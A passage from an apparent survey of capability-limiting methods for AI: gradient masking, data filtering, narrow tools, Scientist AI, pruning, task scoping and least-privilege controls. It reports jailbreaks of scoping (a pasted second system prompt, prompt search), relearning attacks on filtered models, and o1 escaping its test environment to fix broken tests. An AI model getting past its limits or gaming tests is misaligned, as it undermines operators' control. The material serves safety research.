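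### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues train the model on all the data but control where it stores what it learns. Their method, selective gradient masking, is a version of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. Selective gradient masking relies on the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. In the backward pass, the training software calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error.

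1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. Call these weights θ_f and all the others θ_r. In the main experiment, θ_f comprised one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 units in the other main part of the layer.
2. The developer sorts the training text into passages on the subject, passages that are clearly about something else, and passages left unlabelled.
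3. Training treats the three groups differently, as the table shows.
4. When training ends, the developer sets every weight in θ_f to zero, which deletes whatever they stored.

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the unwanted subject | Uses the whole model | Sets the gradients for θ_r to zero | θ_f |
| Clearly about something else | Sets θ_f to zero | Ordinary | θ_r |
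| Unlabelled | Uses the whole model | Ordinary | Both |

The forward mask in the second row trains the remaining weights, θ_r, to work without θ_f, so that they can still function after θ_f is deleted.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using masking to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of performance on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. The masked model needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

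Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 13 million tokens of biology text after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or gradient masking. Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly weaker general performance. When the researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to equalize general performance, the two relearned at a similar rate in the later stages.

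### Why mislabelled text does less harm

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. Gradient masking can partly compensate for such a miss. Early in training, the labelled biology passages teach θ_f to respond to biology. When an unlabelled biology passage arrives, θ_f already contributes to the prediction, so it receives much of the correction even though no mask directs it there. Each such passage makes θ_f better at biology and more likely to learn from the next one.

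Shilov and colleagues measured the remainder, which they call leakage, with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They wanted to remove the Spanish but left 20% of it, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read all the English and about 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

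With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. The method's leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny, and Spanish is easy to tell from English. Hazardous chemistry shares most of its vocabulary and ideas with ordinary chemistry, so more of the hazardous knowledge might end up in θ_r.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried a similar technique in *Memorization Sinks* to stop models from reciting passages that appear many times in the training data, but it worked badly. They reserved some units for repeated passages and trained the remaining units on all other text. The model's general performance was clearly worse than an ordinary model's even before they deleted the reserved units. Deleting them made it worse still, and the damage increased as training went on.

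Ghosal and colleagues identify two causes. The general units never learned from the repeated passages, so they missed the useful examples of ordinary language in them. The general units also came to depend on the units marked for deletion, because the two groups adapted to each other during training.

Shilov and colleagues' design reduces both problems. Most of their text was unlabelled and trained the whole model, and the forward mask discouraged θ_r from depending on θ_f. The subject they withheld was also small and fairly distinct. The 6% slowdown may well be a milder form of the damage that Ghosal and colleagues saw. If so, it would grow with a larger subject or one more closely tied to everything else.

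*Memorization Sinks* proposes letting shared units learn from every passage and giving each repeated passage its own small set of extra units. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing the extra units eliminated more than half of the models' advantage on memorized passages without reducing general performance. The method suits copyright better than security because the shared units may forget a passage's exact wording but can still learn its subject. A developer worried about weapons wants to keep the model from learning the subject at all.

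*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents a compromise that works in larger models. The method adds a separate module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, and with a set probability (one half in the main experiment) it also trains the shared weights. Raising the probability makes the model better at the subject but makes that knowledge harder to separate from the rest of the model. The method also switches on a randomly chosen module during some of the general training, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without it.

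Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It closely matched separate models trained on filtered data. One training run produced five versions, one with no module and four with one module each, while filtering would have needed five runs. A virologist could use a version with the virology module while the public used one without it. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on other subjects. The modular models followed the same pattern. However, the researchers used only about half a million tokens to test whether the models could relearn what was removed, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability.

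### Genome and protein models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation does or to design new molecules. Filtering their training data looks easier than filtering prose, because databases record which organism each sequence comes from. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* announced Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data because anyone can download the model. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses.

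Two groups then retrained Evo 2 on the kind of sequences excluded from its original training. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, recovered part of the missing ability. The retrained model scored 0.59 on a prediction task about a virus it had never seen, where guessing gives 0.5 and a specialized tool scored 0.8. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that what the model learned in retraining carried over easily to close relatives of the viruses used and much less to distant ones.

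Wei and colleagues also examined Evo 2's internal representations before any retraining. A simple statistical model fitted to these representations predicted the effects of mutations in excluded viruses about as well as a model trained without the exclusion, so Evo 2's poor scores had understated what someone could get out of it. Because life shares a common chemistry, a model trained on the DNA of bacteria, plants and animals has probably learned a good deal that also applies to viruses.

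Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training their own protein models, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. The effect grew with model size, as it does in language models. They scored each model by how well its ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it, so the filtered models got 36% of the improvement even though they were trained without viral proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and for some others the filter made almost no difference.

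Retraining restored the lost performance even in the largest model, for about $80 of computing time. Larger models cost more to retrain. They also needed more retraining as a share of their original training, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found in language models. Attackers are also less likely to lack data in this field. Black and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on sequences from public databases.

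### What a model can rebuild from the rest

Even a perfect filter leaves related material behind. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) puts this in terms of information theory. Let D be a sample of harmful documents and Θ the weights of a model trained only on safe text that was drawn independently of D. Then

I(D; Θ) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The weights contain nothing that came from those particular documents. But the safe text may still teach skills that help with the harmful task, and the equation places no limit on how quickly the model would learn the rest.

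The same work shows that relearning speed is an imperfect measure of what knowledge a model lacks. After some of the attention weights in the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model were rewritten in a way that left its outputs unchanged, the model recovered more slowly under attack than the strongly filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. Part of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured could therefore come from how the weights happen to be arranged.

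How much a model can rebuild depends on how much the missing subject has in common with the rest of the training data. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues left one topic out of a collection of children's stories. The filtered model still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training, because it had learned nearly everything it needed from the other stories. For Rathi and Radford's medical text, a similar measure was less than 0.02%. Medicine has a large vocabulary and many facts that appear nowhere else. A dangerous procedure probably falls between these cases, because its rare details depend on common laboratory knowledge.

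Models trained only on old text allow a cleaner test, because nobody could have written about inventions that came later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They and others working on similar projects call these "vintage" models. Levine and colleagues showed a series of vintage models a few short programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991, and gave them 100 attempts at each new programming problem.

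The models solved some of the problems. In one case, the context included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the modern web did far better. The vintage models did improve slowly and steadily as they got larger. So a model can begin to pick up a skill from its context even if that skill was entirely absent from training, at least when someone provides good examples.

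Dangerous material is much harder to define than material written after 1930, but even a date cutoff was hard to enforce. Talkie, whose training text was meant to stop at the end of 1930, has some knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations, because the filter missed documents with wrong dates and old books with modern introductions. Levine and colleagues also used current AI models to train Talkie's conversational manner, which introduced modern habits.

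Most later text is also fairly predictable without any leak, because grammar, arithmetic and ordinary life changed less than technology did. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models by the number of bits they need to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Its own 7-billion-parameter model needed 30% more bits per byte for text from after its cutoff than for earlier text, and talkie needed 41% more.

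The largest language model in these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, so they don't show what a leading model could work out from permitted textbooks. Rathi and Radford suspect that the trend could reverse at some size, with very capable models learning a forbidden subject from a few passages the filter missed or from examples found with a search tool. They would still filter, because a model that has to work out the subject as it goes will probably write a long chain of reasoning about it, which gives a monitoring system much more to detect than a short answer from memory.

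## Building models that do only one kind of task

Data filtering keeps a model from learning one subject while it still learns almost everything else. Some researchers would rather build a system that can do one job and little more. Such a system may have knowledge of only one subject, as a chess program does, or it may have broad knowledge but produce only one kind of output, as a translation system does. The early arguments for safety through narrow AI were mostly about narrow output.

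### Tools and services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue a goal and wanted to make sure the goal was good. Karnofsky objected that software rarely works this way. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. He called this kind of software a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given data D, but the tool then displays its calculation, while the agent carries out A. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can build an AI that only calculates and displays.

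One objection was that a system may need to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that a tool can treat its existing data as fixed and recommend that someone collect more.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extended the idea to AI that outperforms people at every task. In its Comprehensive AI Services model, many separate systems each do a bounded job, and one of those jobs is to develop new services. Together they can be as capable as a single general agent. Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which might benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but still only turns one text into another, and then the task ends. Drexler expects developers who optimize for quality and efficiency to remove whatever doesn't help with the job, leaving components no spare time to plan for world domination. Developers could also test each component separately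 and have competing systems check each other's work.

People who have made this argument recently often also call for a stop to building the alternative. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay revised in 2025, proposes preventing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The essay's website defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, the same three properties as in the Singapore Consensus. In a talk described in Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), Max Tegmark of MIT said that controllable tools have only one or two of these properties.

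### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so they propose Scientist AI, which would have high intelligence, few affordances and no goals. One part, the world model, would generate theories that might explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. The other, the inference machine, would use those theories to calculate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true, without carrying anything over from one question to the next.

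Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the safety argument formally. They want the system to explain human writing without imitating it. If a web page says a drug is harmless, the training data would record that a certain author made this claim on a certain date. Whether the drug really is harmless remains an open question. The predictor, Q, learns to approximate

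Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability of statement y in context x, given a prior P₀ and a dataset Dₙ of n such records.

Scientist AI's training must also ignore whatever happens after the system gives an answer, a condition called consequence invariance. This rules out rewarding the system when its published forecasts come true. An election forecast can change how people vote, so such a reward might teach the system to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

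A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm H with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if

log-odds(H | release) − log-odds(H | withhold) > α.

For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.7, so a limit α of 0.5 would block the answer.

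According to the main theorem, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that does serious harm despite the guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers, and training would not push it to do so. Suppose a disaster requires 20 such errors and each has a one in ten chance of happening by accident. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10²⁰. But if a single flaw causes them all, the chance could be close to one in ten. The result depends heavily on how errors arise in training, which is an empirical question.

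The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also give requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the software that separates claims from facts. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test them. The more modest short-term plan from 2025 was to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail. This offers weaker assurances because that model has already learned to imitate people.

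### Whether tools can compete with agents

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will outcompete tools, however safe the tools are. The first reason is economic. A tool needs a person to act on its output, and that person takes time. If the person's step takes up a share h of the total time and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

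1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

When a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. As the software improves, a company gains more by removing the overseer. The overseer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the humans originally chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, were increasingly deciding games.

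The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. The Go program AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can match any tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can always choose to just answer questions.

This second argument uses a very broad definition of action, which includes a network choosing which part of an image to examine or training software choosing the next example. Neither requires access to outside systems such as email. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a computer, and the finished program could suggest moves to a human player. Trial and error may be necessary to train a very capable system, but that doesn't mean the system must act freely after release.

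Drexler answers the economic argument by saying that customers pay for results, such as a finished design or a car journey, which bounded services can provide. Some of these services may be agents, as long as their tasks are limited. Drexler also argues that people need not approve every step of basic AI research, because the research does not directly affect the world, and that human guidance in applications helps produce what customers want. Karnofsky accepted that someone might build an agent to gain power quickly, but thought that such a person would also ignore theories of how to make agents safe. Security measures would then be needed to stop people from launching dangerous agents.

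Branwen was right about demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies now sell agents because users want them. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

Removing the "execute" step may not be enough either. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner can refuse, but only if they notice that the plan involves this.

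### When a narrow skill needs broad training

A developer who wants a model with narrow knowledge could train it only on examples of the intended task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a task for which this fails. The network is given a string of zeros and ones and must compute the parity of certain digits, which is 1 if the number of ones among them is odd and 0 if it is even. Extra digits at the start of the string indicate which positions to count.

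As a small example, take the string 101101. Switch A selects the first and fourth digits, and switch B selects the second and sixth.

| Switches on | Digits to count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |

If S is the set of switches that are on and Iᵢ is the set of positions selected by switch i, the answer is

y = (Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈Iᵢ} xⱼ) mod 2.

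No two switches select the same position, so a network that has already computed the answers to A and B separately can combine them to get the third row without having to count all four digits at once.

The experiment used strings of 64 digits and four switches, each selecting four positions. With all four switches on, the network had to find the parity of 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, typically within the first 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

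The combined task is hard because even a network that has found 15 of the 16 correct digits can only guess the answer, since the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64 but only 635,376 ways to choose four, so the right positions are much easier to find for the simple tasks. Once the network has learned those tasks, the combined task has four parts instead of 16.

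The networks in this comparison had two hidden layers, so the first could compute the simple answers and the second could combine them. Networks with a single hidden layer also benefited from the mixture, though they learned more slowly and only 19 of 40 succeeded. The researchers conclude that some of the benefit of broad training must come from something other than one layer building on another's results.

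Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real work. They note that a self-driving car does not need training on a broad collection of text. All the extra tasks in their experiment were components of the skill they wanted the model to learn. Similarly, a programming model may need arithmetic and English but not virology. This suggests training a model on both its job and the prerequisites for it, although nobody has a complete list of prerequisites for programming.

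### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If broad training is unavoidable, a developer could train a general model and then remove the parts that its job doesn't need, which is called pruning. Michaud and colleagues calculated an ablation score for each neuron g,

s_g = |average of (L(θ) − L(θ without g))|,

where L is the model's error on the task to be kept. They then removed the neurons with the lowest scores, since these mattered least to that task.

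This would work perfectly if each neuron served only one skill. To test it, they trained networks on two families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their combination. They tried to keep one combination and remove the other. Both combinations relied on many of the same neurons, and pruning quickly damaged the one they wanted to keep. A thousand steps of extra training could restore it. But even after they pruned as much as they could while keeping 98% accuracy on the wanted combination, a little training often partly restored the unwanted one too.

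A thousand training steps would not have been enough to learn such a task from scratch, so some of the machinery for it must have remained after pruning. The result varied with the random starting weights. In some networks the two combinations were separate enough for pruning to remove the unwanted one robustly, but a developer could not assume this in advance.

Michaud and colleagues obtained a cleaner separation by training further on the wanted combination with a penalty called group lasso:

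L(θ) + λ·Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²).

Each group g contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron. Because of the square root, the penalty is lower when the same total squared weight is concentrated in fewer neurons. If two neurons each have a weight vector of length 1, the penalty is 2. If all of that squared weight is in one neuron, its vector has length √2 and the penalty is about 1.4. An ordinary penalty on squared weights would be 2 in both cases, so it would not favour either arrangement.

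After 10,000 steps with λ set to 0.001, the network had far fewer connections and the researchers could prune it more heavily. They could no longer recover the unwanted combination at any level of pruning. This is encouraging, but the network was tiny and the two task families were completely separate by design, while useful skills in a language model overlap much more.

### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

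A third way to make a narrow model is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Michaud and colleagues compared this with pruning and training from scratch, first on recognizing handwritten even digits. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and was 98.7% accurate. The researchers recorded how many neurons and training examples each small network needed to reach 97% accuracy.

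Pruning gave the best combinations of network size and data. Distillation and training from scratch could not consistently reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but heavy pruning could. It often worked best to cut the network down quickly, accept a large loss of accuracy and then train it to recover.

The second comparison was on predicting Python code. The researchers pruned Llama 3.2 1B and retrained it on Python, trained new models from scratch, and distilled others from Llama 3.1 8B. For a given size and amount of new data, pruning again did much better than the other two methods. Group lasso made the language model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python, and simple pruning followed by recovery training seemed more efficient overall.

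These savings apply to someone who already has a general model. The comparison includes the data for specialization but not the much greater resources needed to train Llama. Needing a general model also weakens the safety case for narrow models, because someone must build that model and keep it secure.

Pruning may not have made the language model narrow, either. In one test, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions in the main channel that carries information between layers. After retraining, the model matched the original's error on Python, about 1.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of 27% for the correct token. When they removed random parts instead, the error at the same point was 1.301. If random cuts work as well as targeted ones, the targeted cuts probably did not separate Python skills from everything else.

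The targeting was imperfect because Michaud and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients, as testing every part individually would have taken too much computing. The estimates agreed fairly well with true ablation scores for neurons, with a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale, but hardly at all for the dimensions of the main channel, where it was 0.05. A better method might have found more specialized parts. The researchers also did not test the pruned digit and Python models on other tasks, so nobody knows how much medical knowledge, for example, the Python model retained. Retraining could also restore some of the knowledge that pruning removed, as it did in the parity networks.

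### How specialized models compare with general ones

Michaud and colleagues wrote that, as of 2025, the most competent system in any particular domain was a general one, and that developers usually made specialized models by fine-tuning general ones. They suggested two possible explanations. One is that a general model is a large collection of separate skills, in which case a developer could in principle transfer the useful ones to a smaller model. The other is that its intelligence comes from a single general method, in which case it may be very hard to build a narrow model that does its task equally well.

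Specialized models still succeed at well-defined tasks, as Cursor's Tab model does with code edits. In biology, a specialized tool beat even the retrained Evo 2 at the virus prediction task, though the comparison is unfair because Evo 2's original training excluded such viruses.

Making many narrow models separately can also be expensive, although modular training like that of Roland and colleagues reduces the number of training runs. The shop could use a similar approach to get one model for parcels and another for product advice, but buying a general model and restricting it would probably be cheaper.

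### Dangers within the domain

A narrow model can still be used to do harm within its own field. A model that predicts toxicity, for example, can help chemists avoid poisons or help someone find them. For this reason, Evo 2's developers removed some viruses from its training data, even though the model was already limited to genomes. When a model's subject is dangerous, controlling access to it may matter more than limiting what else it can do.

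Bengio and colleagues similarly note that someone could ask Scientist AI for a weapon design or persuasive propaganda, and they propose using the guardrail to block such answers. For narrow agents, they recommend limiting both what the system knows and what it can do. A laboratory robot, for instance, might control only the equipment for drug discovery. They think such agents might be safe if their abilities are limited enough, but warn that several narrow systems could collude.

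### Narrow tools in combination

Combining narrow tools can also restore broad capabilities. A general agent could use one tool to search the scientific literature, another to design a molecule and a third to order materials. In a five-step task, an agent with 20 tools could call them in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences. Testing each tool separately doesn't test these sequences, and no one can tell what a whole task is for from one harmless-looking part sent to a single tool.

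Even a system that only answers questions can become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer and reports the result in the next question. The complete system then has a goal, even though the predictor still has none. The surrounding program, which may be short, supplies Karnofsky's missing "execute" step.

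Drexler anticipated much of this. The services model includes a service that coordinates the others, and Drexler acknowledges "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services could help people build dangerous agents, and agent-like behaviour might emerge from interactions between services.

Even so, dividing a system into narrow tools gives its operator more places to intervene than having one model do all the work internally. Every call the agent makes to a tool can go through software that records it, checks it or asks a person for approval. The drug-discovery agent might search the literature freely but need a chemist's approval before it orders anything. The agent that chooses the calls needs the closest attention, because it has the general skills that the tools lack.

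## Confining a general model to an approved domain

A shop that buys a general model usually confines it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context. A Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, relied on one for its customer chatbot, but Delcourt, Baek and colleagues recount that visitors easily got around it and had the chatbot write Python scripts at the dealership's expense. The researchers suggest the computer security rule of denying everything by default and allowing only what someone has approved. ICLGuard instead blocks listed tasks and leaves the rest open. For a shop, the approved list is much shorter because it covers only orders, deliveries and products, while a list of everything else would never end.

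### Accept and reject queries

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call this task scoping and define it exactly. Let D be the set of accept queries, which fall within the approved domain. Every other possible query is a reject query. A scoped model f should give

f(q) = a useful answer if q ∈ D, and f(q) = ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ stands for a refusal. The model fails if it answers a reject query or refuses an accept query, and also if its answers to accept queries get worse. In ordinary safety training the model refuses a small set of requests and answers the rest. Scoping reverses the proportions, so most of what the model has to refuse will never appear in its training data.

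The researchers compared six methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All six included a system prompt that named the approved tasks and told the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else.

- Prompting added nothing further.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on correct answers to accept queries and on the refusal sentence for reject queries.
- Preference training showed the model a real answer and a refusal for each query, and trained it to prefer the right one.
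- The probe left the model alone. A small separate network read the model's activations for each query and decided whether to let it through.
- Circuit breakers scrambled the model's activations for reject queries.
- The combination applied fine-tuning first and circuit breakers afterwards.

In one experiment on Mistral 7B, the approved domain was six kinds of language task, including summarization and judging sentiment. The reject queries in training were school mathematics and working out the result of a described function. The test added two kinds of reject query that were not in training, question answering and general requests such as recipes. The table gives task scores from 0 to 1 and refusals as percentages.

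| Method | Task score | Accept queries refused | Reject queries refused, kinds in training | Reject queries refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.25 | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 1 | 100 | 54 |
| Probe | – | 19 | 100 | 91 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Combination | 0.46 | 7 | 100 | 54 |

With every training method, the model refused nearly all the reject queries of the kinds used in training, so a developer who tested only on those would see little difference between the methods. They differed on kinds of reject queries that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning made the model much better at its approved tasks, but it refused fewer of these new queries than it had with the prompt alone. Combining fine-tuning with circuit breakers kept the higher task score and led the model to refuse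 about twice as many new queries as fine-tuning alone, though still far fewer than circuit breakers alone.

The researchers also swapped the domains, approving mathematics and programming and using the six language tasks as reject queries in training. Circuit breakers refused 96% of the new kinds of query, the probe 93%, preference training 78%, the combination 64%, fine-tuning 52% and prompting 28%. The combination also wrongly refused 26% of the accept queries.

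Fine-tuning probably did better after the swap partly because its reject queries were more varied. Yunis and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of reject examples at 2,048 while drawing them from increasingly many kinds of task. Circuit breakers did relatively well with only a few kinds of task, while fine-tuning was much stronger with many. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128. The researchers recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe, since varied off-topic requests are easy to collect. Circuit breakers suit developers who lack varied examples, but they are hard to tune, and a small change in the number of training steps can change the result a lot.

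Circuit breakers also make a model refuse by producing nonsense. When asked for a letter to its younger self, a model restricted to sentiment analysis repeated "words" and "TV". A shop using such a model would need extra software to detect this output and send the customer a polite sentence instead.

The domain can be narrow. In one test, the model had to summarize news articles and refuse to summarize anything else. Most methods achieved this if the training data included other summarization requests as reject queries.

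### When users push against the boundary

These figures come from users who ask for the forbidden task directly. Yunis and colleagues also tried seven attacks on Mistral. In one, the user pasted in a second system prompt that approved the forbidden task. In another, the user made an approved request before the forbidden one. A third used a language model to search for prompts that worked. Prompting and fine-tuning worked poorly against these attacks. The probe, circuit breakers and the combination did better, but none came close to stopping everything.

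The models' activations suggest a reason. Fine-tuning and preference training changed the activations mainly towards the end of the query, while circuit breakers changed them throughout, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to get around the restriction.

Larger models did better at scoping in these experiments, but the largest had only 8 billion parameters. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a multilingual test of whether agents stay within their intended purpose, covers a wider range of model sizes. It reports that even the strongest models evaluated fell far short of reliably refusing off-topic requests. Prompts that directed the model back to the question or to its instructions helped substantially, and organizations that can't retrain a model can still try them.

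### Limiting the computation behind each request

A model that has learned to refuse a request still has the ability to carry it out. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose instead making the ability unavailable while the model handles the request. They borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each user only the access that the task requires. They define privilege in a language model as reachability, meaning the set of internal computations that the model can carry out while answering a request. A setting g controls this set. Whatever the model can compute at one level of g, it can also compute at every higher level.

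To build such a control, the developer replaces selected weight matrices with a product of two others, B and A. At setting g the model uses only the first g parts of the product,

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g,

where bᵢ is a column of B and aᵢ is a row of A. Each part takes one measurement of the input and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. With g at 128, the layer can produce only combinations of 128 vectors, and no wording of the prompt will bring in the 129th. The stored weights stay the same throughout, so the operator can restore full privilege for the next request. The developer does have to fine-tune the converted model once beforehand, at both full and reduced settings. When the researchers simply cut parts from a model without this training, its predictions collapsed.

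At run time, a monitor collects signals about the request, an allocator chooses g, and an enforcer applies it. Rauba and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1B with small puzzles, one of which asks whether a string of brackets is balanced. Suppose the string is `{}([()[[{}]]])`. The example below applies one of their procedures to invented probabilities.

1. The allocator starts at the lowest setting, 128. The model gives "true" a probability of 55% and "false" 45%.
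2. The monitor measures uncertainty as 1 minus the larger probability, which is 0.45. The operator's limit is 0.2, so the allocator raises g to the maximum of 2,048.
3. The model runs again with every part of its matrices available. It now gives "true" 97%, and the system returns that answer.

A simple string such as `[]` would probably pass at the first step, and the rest of the model would stay switched off.

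The table compares this rule with four others on the bracket puzzle and on the task of deciding whether a string of letters contains "aba". The figures are averages over target accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95%.

| Rule for choosing g | Brackets, accuracy (%) | Brackets, average g | Letters, accuracy (%) | Letters, average g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 99 | 2,048 | 100 | 2,048 |
| Always the minimum | 87 | 128 | 76 | 128 |
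| One level fixed in advance | 91 | 469 | 92 | 597 |
| Raise step by step when uncertain | 90 | 240 | 89 | 291 |
| Jump to the maximum when uncertain | 90 | 315 | 90 | 859 |

Raising g step by step halved the average privilege compared with a fixed level but lowered accuracy by one to three points. It also requires running the model several times on hard puzzles.

These rules are a flawed means of control because they give more privilege to requests that the model finds difficult, whoever is asking. A difficult question about nerve agents would get the whole model. Rauba and colleagues suggest that an allocator could also consider the user's role and the risk of the request, but their experiments use only the prompt. The size of g is also a loose measure of what a model can do. Llama 3.2 1B was still 96% to 98% accurate on all three of their puzzles at its lowest setting, a sixteenth of the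 maximum, so a forbidden ability might survive the same cut just as easily.

A more selective version is closer to what a shop needs. The researchers searched a small Qwen model for combinations of layers where a reduction would lower scores on chemistry questions without lowering them on other subjects. They found combinations that worked for chemistry alone and for chemistry and biology together.

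Rauba and colleagues also checked whether a low setting of g removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to ignore the bracket puzzle and write a poem about the moon. With g at 512 or more, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's activations. At 64 or less it could not, and the model's ordinary accuracy on the puzzle had also collapsed. This is decent evidence that the ability was removed for this puzzle. But they did not test the restriction against adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning, and they warn that either might bring a suppressed ability back. Anyone who holds the weights could also undo the restriction by setting g to its maximum.

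### Training a model to fail elsewhere

Someone who gives a model away cannot rely on a setting that the recipient controls. Non-transferable learning tries to build the boundary into the weights, so that the model works on one kind of data and fails on another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, developed it for image classifiers, mainly to protect a company's investment in a model. Their training minimizes

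L = L_allowed − min(β, α·L_blocked·D).

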